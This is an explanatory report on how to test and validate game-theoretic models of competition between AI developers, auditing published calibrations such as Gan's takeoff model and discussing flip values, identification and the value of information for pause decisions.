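# How to validate models of the AI race when no such race has been run before

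## What AI race models claim and why they are hard to check

An AI race model is a mathematical or simulated account of rival companies or states that choose how fast and how safely to develop advanced artificial intelligence. Rivals benefit from being ahead, and they can get ahead by spending less time and money on safety. The modeller works out how much safety remains once each rival has responded to the others' choices. Researchers use such models to argue about mergers between AI developers, limits on computing power, openness about capabilities and agreements to slow down.

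These models describe a race to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change economies and the balance of power about as deeply as industrialisation did. Modellers can prove what follows from their assumptions, but no such race has ever finished, so they have no direct way to learn whether those assumptions hold.

### A race in one formula

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum of μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s,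 where s is the winner's safety level. The losers' safety levels don't affect these probabilities.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

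Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε, which is an expected loss of ε/n. Gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ/(en) exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety.

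With μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. A higher μ lowers the risk because skill then counts for more and skimping on safety gives less of an advantage. The report also has formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas to a few cases.

| Teams | Ceiling μ | Enmity e | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
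|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on the other settings, as the last two rows show. Every input is assumed rather than taken from data.

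Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score wins for certain. In their model, if two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 98% chance when m is 20. Public knowledge can then lower risk, if states discover that they are far apart and relax, or raise it, if they discover that they are close and slash safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. The mathematics in both papers can be correct, in which case whether AI developers ought to reveal their capabilities to one another would depend largely on m, and neither paper's derivation includes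 a measurement of it.

### What patent races contributed

Much of the theory behind AI race models comes from the economics of patents and predates the interest in AI. In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Loury (1979) modelled identical firms that each pay for a random completion date, with the whole prize going to the earliest. When more firms compete, each spends less, yet the first invention arrives sooner because more of them are trying. Too many firms enter, and they duplicate one another's work. In later models, firms can watch each other. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg et al., 1983) showed that firms compete hard while they are nearly level and drop out once a rival is far enough ahead. If firms see their rivals' progress only after a delay, however, a follower can catch up before the leader responds. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*,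 Harris and Vickers (1985) showed that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. When they added technological luck in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader made greater efforts than the follower, and efforts rose as the gap closed. That claim, at least, could be checked against a record of a real race. None of these models includes a disaster that strikes winner and loser alike, or a choice between speed and safety. They therefore can't address findings such as that of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which lagging players tended to choose the unsafe option.

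### Fragmentation, racing and pacing

Two models from 2026 focus on a shared disaster. One of them, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, when a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, AGI arrives sooner, and the risk that it brings catastrophe rises.

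Their model also has a critical market size. The firms' expected payoff from reaching AGI is positive below that size and negative above it, but they race even when it is negative. Dziuda explained in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on catastrophic risk changes sign at the critical size, and with few competitors extra resources can make development safer. A government that restricts computing power would therefore need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical size.

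In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would do this without a government making them.

The model has two firms, each of which chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of AI alignment research, rises at a constant speed g, slower than racing. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms face some chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. This chance stays the same or rises as the gap widens. Until a disaster happens, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress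 lowers it at rate β, with α larger than β.

The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant disaster rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the model's actual risk. Fudenberg and Koh focus on equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race, and they find three regions.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Either one can break away from a pact and secure at least the payoff from joint racing, whatever the other does, and that payoff beats pacing forever.
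- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium and pacing is. Even against a rival that never slows down, a leader at the threshold gains by holding back for a while.

When the effective hazard lies between the model's two cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9. Both firms would prefer joint pacing, but a leader that expects its rival to race whatever happens earns 0.3396 by slowing until the rival draws level and 0.3448 by racing on, so it races.

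Even under the pacing strategy, the leader in this model races forever if the safety threshold is far behind at the start. Secrecy also makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm whose internal progress becomes visible only after a lag can build a lead before its rival reacts. Over part of the range of risks, pacing survives only if that lag is short enough.

Small disagreements about inputs can move the model from one region to another. Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.3, with α still 2 and β still 1. If safety advances at half of racing speed, the hazard is below the lower cutoff of 0.5, and only racing is possible. If safety advances at nine tenths of racing speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. No one has a way to measure the speed of safety progress in units of AI capability.

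*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much darker conclusion about high risk. It treats the race as an investment problem in which the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, and derives a "suicide region" where firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. In that region, the risk of a shared catastrophe does not restrain them, however large the catastrophe would be. Much of the conflict with Fudenberg and Koh probably comes from how the models define the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race has no finish line and firms earn profits until disaster strikes, so a firm that waits still has something to protect. Further mathematical analysis will not show which model is closer to the AI industry.

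### What nobody has observed

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) write in *To regulate or not* that they needed a model because sufficient data was "not yet available". In the model, developers either follow safety precautions or skip them. Skipping them multiplies a developer's speed by v but brings a setback with probability p. When the final prize is near, skipping precautions spreads through the population even though everyone would do better with them, provided that p is between 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v). For developers who gain 50% in speed, that means a risk between 33% and 78%. Below 33%, enforcing the precautions makes society worse off in the model. The best course for a regulator therefore depends on v and p, and Han and colleagues had to assume values for both.

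There is far more to look at now than in 2019, since AI developers have been releasing competing systems for years. Four gaps remain.

No AI race has ended, so nobody can say from experience whether there is a finish line, how much the winner takes, or whether a small lead at the end matters. The models differ most on these assumptions.

The disaster has not happened either, but this is only weak evidence that the hazard is low. Suppose the most capable systems have been above the safety threshold for the four years since the end of 2022. A constant hazard of 0.01 a year would give a 96% chance of no disaster in that time, and even a hazard of 0.75 a year would give a 5% chance. At the usual 5% significance level, four years without a disaster therefore rule out only hazards above 0.75 a year. If the most capable systems were below the threshold all along, those years provide no information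 about the hazard above it.

The few competitors at the frontier are not independent of one another, because they hire from the same pool of researchers and learn from each other's products. Ideally, we would test the claim that fragmentation raises risk by comparing many AI industries, some concentrated and some crowded, but there is only one industry, with one history.

Finally, nearly every race model starts from developers' capability and safety effort, which are both hard to observe from outside. Outsiders see a system when its developer releases it, which may be long after the developer began using it. Safety effort is even harder to observe, because a published policy does not show how much safety work a team skipped to meet a deadline.

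### The vocabulary of testing

Anyone can recompute the risks in the table above from the formulas, and a careful reader can check the formulas against the assumptions. Engineers call this verification. A race model could pass these checks even if AI developers behaved nothing like the teams in it, so comparing the model with their actual behaviour is a separate job.

Validation tests whether a model is accurate enough for a stated use, based on evidence that played no part in building it. A bathroom scale that is off by half a kilo is accurate enough for tracking body weight over a year, but not for weighing out flour. Likewise, a race model might be good enough to predict how soon rivals match a new product but useless for predicting whether they would honour a pause.

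Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its output matches chosen target values. A cook whose oven runs cool turns the dial up until a thermometer inside reads 180 degrees. The reading matches the target because the cook made it match, so it doesn't prove that the oven will hold its heat at 240. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a race model with calibrated numbers.

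In a backtest, the model receives only the information available at some past date and forecasts what followed. A household could backtest its method for predicting winter heating bills by hiding every bill after last October and using the method to predict them. Hiding the outcome is hard because whoever designed the method may remember that the winter was cold.

A stylized fact is a broad regularity that holds across several data sources and that a model should reproduce. For example, restaurants are fuller on Saturdays than on Tuesdays. Many individual evenings break the pattern, but a model of the restaurant trade in which Tuesdays were usually busier than Saturdays would be wrong.

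A parameter is identified if the data can single out one value for it, rather than fitting many values equally well. If the bill for two coffees and a cake is £7, coffee could be £2 and cake £3, or coffee could be £3 and cake £1. A second bill, for one of each, would determine both prices.

Race models have the same problem. In the earlier example, two teams know nothing about anyone's capability. If an observer learned that both chose a safety level of one half, that wouldn't reveal whether the ceiling and enmity were both 1 or both 0.5, because either pair of values produces exactly that choice. But if each team knew its own capability, the risk of disaster would be 67% under the first pair and 78% under the second.

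## Deciding what the model has to get right

Before collecting any data, whoever tests a race model should write down the decision the model is meant to inform, the output that decision depends on, and the output's flip value, which is the value at which the better choice changes. Testers need the flip value to know how accurate the model must be, because a three-month forecast error can reverse the decision if the forecast is close to the flip value but is harmless if it is far from it.

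### A pause and its flip value

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through a case that has all three. The question is whether two rival powers could sustain an agreement to pause frontier AI. The model's key output is catch-up time, which is how long a follower would need to reach a leader that had stopped advancing. If the follower cheats, the leader has about that long to find out and respond.

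In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival never responds, but only 1 if inspectors catch it in time, because the rival then resumes the race. So a country gains nothing on average by cheating if its chance of escaping detection is at most (2.5 − 1)/(3.2 − 1), or about 68%. If inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of escaping for w months is e^(−mw), so mw must be at least 0.383 to remove the gain from cheating.

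Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause, so m can be at most 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a flip value of 6.89 months. If catch-up time is any shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth.

Catch-up time is 12 months when the pause begins. It shrinks because computing power keeps growing while capabilities stay fixed, so a secret project that starts later catches up faster. Catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year, passes the flip value at month 18.9 of the pause, and reaches 5.74 months after two years.

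The next step is to list the assumptions that change the catch-up time or the flip value, and to mark which ones anyone can observe now. The third column shows how long the pause remains supportable when one assumption changes. The judgments about what is observable are not Gan's.

| Assumption | Value in the example | If it changes | Observable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's lag behind the leader | 6 months | No lag: never supportable | Partly, from released systems |
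| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from the leader's work (diffusion) | 81% | 41%: until month 2.5 | Not directly |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Every 3 months: until month 10.9 | Present growth only |
| Time needed to restart development | None | 2 months: until month 10.9 | No |
| Cost of monitoring | 27 per unit | Half: until month 31.8. Double: never | No |
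| Leader's share of control after a race | 50% | 55%: until month 10.8 | No |

The lag is the most visible of these inputs, but it is not enough to make the decision. A follower six months behind that keeps pace entirely through its own research catches up in six months, which is too fast for any agreement in the example. A follower with the same lag that relies mostly on diffusion takes 12 months, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. In a simpler version of Gan's model, where the follower's own research runs at constant speed, the pause can begin only if diffusion supplies at least about a quarter of the follower's progress. Tests of the model for this decision should therefore concentrate on diffusion.

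Catch-up time may also be the wrong output. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. If the prize goes to whoever finishes first, cheating doesn't win it for the follower in this calibration. The 6.89-month threshold matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

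Governments considering domestic rules need a different output from the model. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers tentative proposals for regulating the speed of American AI development. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay development by no more than 12 months. Without protection, the most capable system in the scenario would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so safety research must halve the risk about 5.8 times. That takes 17.2 months at the assumed productivity if all computing power goes to safety. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so it may last up to 30 months with the permitted delay. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as assumed. Even that is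 not enough, because development needs computing power too.

Nobody has measured this productivity. The 12-month allowance is a judgment about how long a rival would need to catch up. If the rival needed six months, the required productivity would rise to 17.2/24, or 0.72, of the assumed value.

### Adequacy for purpose

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker argues that people should test a model for a particular use rather than for truth in general. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), she defends the view that a model is adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Adequacy therefore depends on the user, the method and the circumstances, as well as on how the model represents its subject. For example, very accurate equations can be inadequate for explaining something if they are too complicated for anyone to follow.

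Modellers know that most models are false in some respects, so they learn nothing by asking whether a race model is true. Parker also warns that a model's past successes may have little bearing on a new use. For example, two versions of Gan's simpler model both give a catch-up time of 12 months, but one has a lead of four months and the other a lead of eight. With the four-month lead, a 10% cut in diffusion adds about 0.8 months of catch-up time and a 10% cut in the follower's own research adds about 0.4. With the eight-month lead, these figures are reversed. Either version would do for forecasting catch-up time under present policies, but they would support opposite choices for a government deciding between tighter security at its laboratories, which slows diffusion, and export controls on chips, which slow the follower's own research.

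The best test of a model is to use it for its intended purpose several times and count the successes. A model that forecasts the next day's wind power can be tested this way every day. For a model of how radioactive material would spread after a reactor accident, engineers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well the model reproduces the spread of other materials in other places. Parker points out that success on flat ground is only weak support if the reactor stands among hills. Models of the AI race also depend on indirect tests, and this report later discusses how much such tests can show.

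Parker's main example is a computer model of the Rhine delta that Haasnoot and colleagues built to screen and rank Dutch water policies through the end of the century. They couldn't wait to compare its projections with what happened, so they used other checks. They simulated past years and checked whether the model put the water in key lakes on the correct side of the levels at which serious damage begins. A model that passes this check can help a planner who has to know whether a threshold will be crossed, even if it gets the exact water level wrong. They also asked experts whether the model's response to changes in the dikes was plausible. Parker observes that they never explained why passing these checks was enough, and race modellers will also find this difficult to explain for their own checks.

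When the evidence is too weak for one purpose, Parker suggests looking for a less demanding one. A modeller who can't forecast catch-up time to within three months may still be able to show that a catch-up time below seven months is a real possibility. That could justify preparing a plan to restart development quickly, but not writing an expiry date into a treaty.

### Models as caricatures and fables

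Some theorists would object that this misunderstands what a theoretical model is for. Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, distinguish approximations, which are meant to be close to the truth, from caricatures, which deliberately distort a situation to isolate one feature. One of their examples is Michael Spence's model of education as a signal to employers, in which going to college does not make workers more productive. Spence did not believe this, but he assumed it so that the effect of signalling would stand out.

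Rubinstein (2006), in *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist*, compares models to fables, which are "not meant to be testable". He argues that someone can devise an experiment to defeat any combination of reasonable assumptions. One of his examples is hyperbolic discounting, a theory of impatience that many behavioural economists had adopted because it fitted experiments better than the standard theory. Rubinstein offered 354 people either $1,000 in eight months or $500 in six months and $500 in ten. The theory implies that the vast majority would choose the split payment, but 54% preferred the single sum. If every theory fails somewhere, one failure is a poor reason to discard a theory that clarifies something.

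This is a good defence of a model like that of Armstrong and colleagues. Readers can see why its teams skimp on safety without measuring enmity, and adding chip supplies, hiring and export rules might obscure the reason. Putting estimated numbers into the formula could even mislead readers by making a thought experiment look like a forecast.

Caricatures can still be tested, though not by numerical fit. Gibbard and Varian propose checking whether a conclusion survives when the modeller distorts reality in a different way. The claim that more rivals mean more danger does fairly well, because it holds in Armstrong's model when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. The claim that a high enough risk makes rivals slow down does badly, because it holds in Fudenberg and Koh's model but fails in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic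 Risk*. Agreement between caricatures is only moderate evidence, however, since modellers borrow assumptions from one another.

The defence fails once somebody quotes a model's numbers to support a policy. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes the finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer on how this happens. A theorist, Q, shows that X follows from certain assumptions. Others shorten this to "Q shows that X" and start treating X as a plausible claim about the world. When a sceptic attacks the assumptions, they reply that all models are unrealistic, or that X should be taken seriously until the data refute it.

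A briefing could easily misuse the 18.9-month figure in the same way, by reporting only that a pause can last that long. That would omit two of Gan's warnings. He presents his dates as conditional on the stated inputs, "not estimated treaty lifetimes", and he says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. Neither Rubinstein's argument nor Gibbard and Varian's would justify such a briefing. Rubinstein thinks very few models in economic theory can support serious advice. Gibbard and Varian hold that anyone who extrapolates to a new situation must believe that accurate conclusions depend on accurate assumptions, and a pause between AI powers would be a new situation.

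In *Chameleon models in economics*, Hatcher and Minford (2023) reply to Pfleiderer that economists should put models with dubious assumptions through rigorous empirical tests instead of rejecting them in advance. That is sensible where tests exist, but it doesn't settle what to believe about the parts of a race model that nobody can test yet. Not having been refuted is too weak a standard for a number in a policy paper, and the people quoting the number should have to show why its inputs are credible.

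### What a test is worth

Tests take time and money, and some could not change the decision whatever their results. Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, contrasts the measures of fit used in classical statistics, which are the same whatever the model is for, with the value of information in decision theory. The value of information is how much learning something before choosing improves the expected result.

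Suppose a government must decide whether to support a pause. Supporting it is worth +10 if the follower's catch-up time is long (above the flip value) and −10 if it is short. Not supporting it is worth 0. A test of the race model gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the catch-up time is long or short.

If the government begins with a probability of 0.5 that catch-up time is long, a pause has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, no better than doing nothing. With the test:

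- Half the time the result is "long". The probability of long then rises to 0.8, and pausing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6.
- Half the time the result is "short". The probability of long falls to 0.2, pausing would be worth −6, and the government does nothing and gets 0.

The expected payoff with the test is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. Without it the payoff was 0, so the test is worth 3.

Now suppose the initial probability of long is 0.9. Pausing without a test is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The test gives "short" with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. After that result, the probability of long is still 0.18/0.26, or 0.69, and pausing is worth about 3.8. The government therefore pauses after either result, and its expected payoff is still 8, so the test is worth nothing.

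With these payoffs, an 80% accurate test has value only when the initial probability of a long catch-up time lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Higher stakes can change that range. Suppose a pause with a short catch-up time had a payoff of −40 instead of −10. A government starting at a probability of 0.9 would expect 9 − 4 = 5 from pausing without the test. With the test, it would now pause only after a "long" result, for an expected payoff of 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 = 6.4, so the test would add 1.4. A government that is already confident may therefore still benefit from a test if a mistake would be very harmful.

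### Matching the evidence to the claim

A model that leaves out the follower could have every domestic number right and still rank policies wrongly. In Gan's scenario, a ceiling on monthly risk cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% if the follower is left out. With the follower racing, the same ceiling raises the global chance from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in development and lets the follower catch up when systems are most dangerous.

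| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of an effect | More rivals raise the risk | The effect survives in models with different simplifications, and real or experimental behaviour moves the same way |
| Ranking of policies | Slowing diffusion buys more time than slowing the follower's own research | The order holds across the plausible range of inputs and after rivals respond |
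| Size | Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months of catch-up time | Measured inputs, a margin of error, and accurate results on data that played no part in the calibration |
| Date | A pause is supportable until month 18.9 | Everything needed for size, plus evidence for the starting point, the growth rates and the flip value, and a record of accurate dated forecasts |

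## Finding out what an existing calibration rests on

A claim about a size or a date is only as reliable as its inputs. Published race models usually list those inputs in a parameter table, which a tester should audit before collecting new data. The audit has five steps.

1. List every number in the model, including those inside the equations, such as exponents.
2. Sort the numbers into four classes. An input is measured if someone observed that quantity, taken from judgment if it is an informed person's estimate, assumed if the modeller simply chose it, and fitted if the modeller solved for the value that makes the output hit a target.
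3. Trace each target to its source and classify it in the same way. A parameter fitted to a guess is still a guess, even with five decimal places.
4. Count the fitted parameters and the independent targets.
5. Change the inputs one at a time. Note which results move, and which changes make the fit impossible.

The count matters because a modeller who fits as many parameters as there are targets will usually hit every target, even with a bad model. A straight line, for example, has two free parameters, slope and height, so it can pass through any two points, and only a third point can show that a line doesn't fit.

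Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wrote two papers in November 2026 that suit this exercise because he labels the status of every row in his parameter tables. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is about competing companies. *Agreements Have a Clock*, in which Gan derives the 18.9-month limit on a pause, is about two countries. Both use the same model of AI takeoff.

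### The takeoff model

Takeoff here means the period between two milestones. It begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability F runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. A lab with computing power K spends a share x of it on capability research, and capability grows at the rate

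dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

The exponent ε is 0.5, so a lab that quadruples its research compute only doubles its research speed. The function φ(F) is research productivity, which rises tenfold over the takeoff because better AI speeds up AI research. Compute doubles every six months and so grows eightfold in 18 months, which makes research at the end √8 × 10, or about 28, times as fast as at the start. Capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway mark and only three more to reach the end.

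The hazard of catastrophe per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger from a system of capability F, which accumulates for as long as the system is in use. The term k(F) is the danger from each further gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both by the same proportion. At the usual level of safety research, S grows by 0.086 a month, so each month of research reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. If H is the total hazard over the whole takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75% corresponds to H = 1.386.

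A lab that slows down reaches each capability level with more safety knowledge, but also spends more months exposed to the risks at that level. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only add danger in Gan's calibration.

### Six parameters, six targets

Neither paper uses a measured parameter. Compute growth comes closest. Gan notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. But the parameter describes all the computing power a lab will own during a future takeoff, and Gan lists it as an assumption. The fitted parameters are as follows.

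| Fitted parameter | Value | Target | Status of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed (θ) | 0.0175 | 18-month takeoff at full speed | Judgment |
| Hazard scale | 0.381 | 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed | Judgment |
| Growth of safety knowledge (σ) | 0.0861 a month | 40% chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause | Judgment about a different policy |
| Contest sensitivity (κ) | 0.0750 a month | Labs spend 50% of compute on research | Assumed |
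| Follower's own research speed | 0.00162 a month | 6-month lag | Judgment |
| Diffusion rate (δ) | 0.106 a month | 12-month catch-up time | Judgment |

There are as many targets as parameters, so none are left over to test the model. The targets are also less independent than they look, because five of the six come from a single blog post. The AI Futures Project offered the 18 months, the 75% and the 40% "for the sake of example", after saying it was very uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. It put the American lead over China at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the group has misjudged how AI progress works, several of these numbers are probably wrong.

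Another problem is that the AI Futures Project gave the 40% for a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan applies it to a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues and compute stays constant, and solves for the value of σ that produces 40%. At σ = 0.0861, the pause itself adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, and the knowledge gained cuts the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The total of 0.511 gives a probability of 40%. The arithmetic is right, but nobody at the AI Futures Project said that such a pause would have this effect, and most of the benefit of delay in both papers depends on σ.

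Ten further inputs to the paper on labs are assumptions. For example, Gan assumes that half of the full-speed hazard comes from having systems in use and half from advancing them, and that three quarters of that hazard arrives in the upper half of the capability scale. He calls the numbers illustrative and says they are not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of catastrophe risk.

Forecasters with larger models have the same difficulty. Only some of the values in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) rest on data, and its creators call the rest "intuitive guesses". The research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, counts 33 parameters in that model and replaces them with eight. These are also educated guesses, but the note proposes ways to measure some of them, such as randomised trials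 of how much AI speeds up developers' work. Every audit should likewise list ways to measure guessed values.

### How the race between labs gets its numbers

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs each choose a constant share of compute for capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, the labs compete for a commercial prize. Each lab's probability of winning is proportional to e^(−κT), where T is the number of months from the start until it finishes. With κ at 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^0.9, or about 2.5.

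Labs in this model decide how fast to go by looking at the value of a month, meaning the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove. They slow down as long as that value exceeds a hurdle. If one rule binds all the labs and maximises their joint payoff, the hurdle is just their discount rate of 0.25% a month. For each of N racing labs it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the discount rate and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, which Gan sets at one half. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each lab counts only one Nth of the hazard its own speed adds. The other term is the chance of taking the prize from rivals.

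At a research share of 50%, the value of a month is 8.25%. Discounting and the neglected hazard account for 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%. Gan attributes the remaining 7.5% to the contest, so he sets κ to 7.5% / (2 × 0.5) = 0.075. This makes κ, the contest's sensitivity, a residual, so the method would still give 0.075 if labs spent half their compute on research for a reason the model omits, such as overconfidence about safety. The target also fixes only the product of κ and the prize, π. A prize half as large with a contest twice as sensitive would satisfy the same condition, so κ can't be identified without measuring the prize.

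The main result is that takeoff lasts 18 months when labs race and would last 69 under a common rule. The 18 months are an input, because Gan fitted research speed so that takeoff lasts 18 months at a 50% research share, and then fitted the contest so that labs choose that share.

The 69 months are a genuine output. The common rule sets research at 0.06% of compute, and the arrival date T at any share x follows from

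e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

where x₀ is 50%, T₀ is 18 months and γ is 0.0578, the monthly growth rate of research capacity. Here x₀/x is about 833 and its square root is 28.9. Multiplying by 1.83 and adding 1 gives 53.8, which corresponds to 69 months. This extends an assumed square-root law to a research share more than 800 times smaller than the one at which Gan fitted it.

The next table shows how the two numbers change under other inputs. The entries are Gan's except for the 48, 58 and 17, which come from putting his research shares into the arrival formula.

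| Change | Racing labs (months) | Common rule (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 69 |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, contest refitted | 36 | 84 |
| Full-speed catastrophe probability is 25%, contest refitted | 18 | 48 |
| Safety knowledge grows 25% faster | 17 | 58 |
| Contest half as sensitive | 29 | 69 |
| Contest twice as sensitive | 15 | 69 |

The common rule is slower in every row, by a factor of 2.3 to 4.7. The direction of the difference looks reliable within this family of models, but its size does not.

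Gan also estimates how much of the danger comes from the contest. In his model, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe and the common rule 6%. Removing the contest closes 91% of that gap if he removes it first, but only 39% if he first makes each lab count all the hazard it causes. With an assumed full-speed probability of catastrophe of 25%, the figures are 69% and 20%. The 91% depends on the order of the changes and the assumed risk, so anyone who quotes it should state both.

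### When the parameters cannot hit the target

Some combinations of inputs defeat the fit altogether, and these failures are the closest thing to a test in either paper.

If the assumed danger is low enough, the calibration leaves no role for the contest. The value of a month at the 50% share is proportional to cumulative hazard. Lowering the full-speed catastrophe probability to 11.8% reduces cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.126, and the value of a month from 8.25% to 0.75%. Discounting and the neglected hazard already account for that 0.75%. Below 11.8%, labs would use more than half their compute for research even without a contest, so matching the 50% share would require a negative κ, as if the prize went to latecomers.

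The model produces a 50% research share with a catastrophe probability of 75% and a κ of 0.075, but also with a probability of 11.8% and no contest. An outsider who saw labs spending half their compute on research therefore couldn't tell whether they feared losing to rivals or thought the risk was small. The low figure is plausible, since Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe were 5% to 10%, although he argues that the probability during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate. The difference matters for policy, since a rule that removes the contest would do little about labs that race because they think it is safe.

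The fit also fails if takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. The value of a month is the hazard removed by extra safety knowledge minus the hazard added by longer exposure. At a 50% research share, these are about 10.8% and 2.6% a month in an 18-month takeoff, and 11.0% and 6.4% in a nine-month one. The exposure hazard is higher in the shorter takeoff because the same total danger falls in half the time. The value of a month then peaks at a research share of 16% and declines beyond it. Gan can still find a κ that satisfies the equation at 50%, but that share is now worse for the lab than those just above or below it. A lab whose rivals stay at 50% would do better either by nearly stopping research or by putting everything except its safety budget into it.

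If Gan keeps κ at 0.075 instead of refitting it, labs still race when takeoff is short. Facing a nine-month takeoff, they put 95% of compute into research and finish in seven months. The assumption that they would settle at 50% no longer holds. The fit fails in the same way if the 40% target rises above about 49%, or if having systems in use accounts for more than about 79% of the full-speed hazard.

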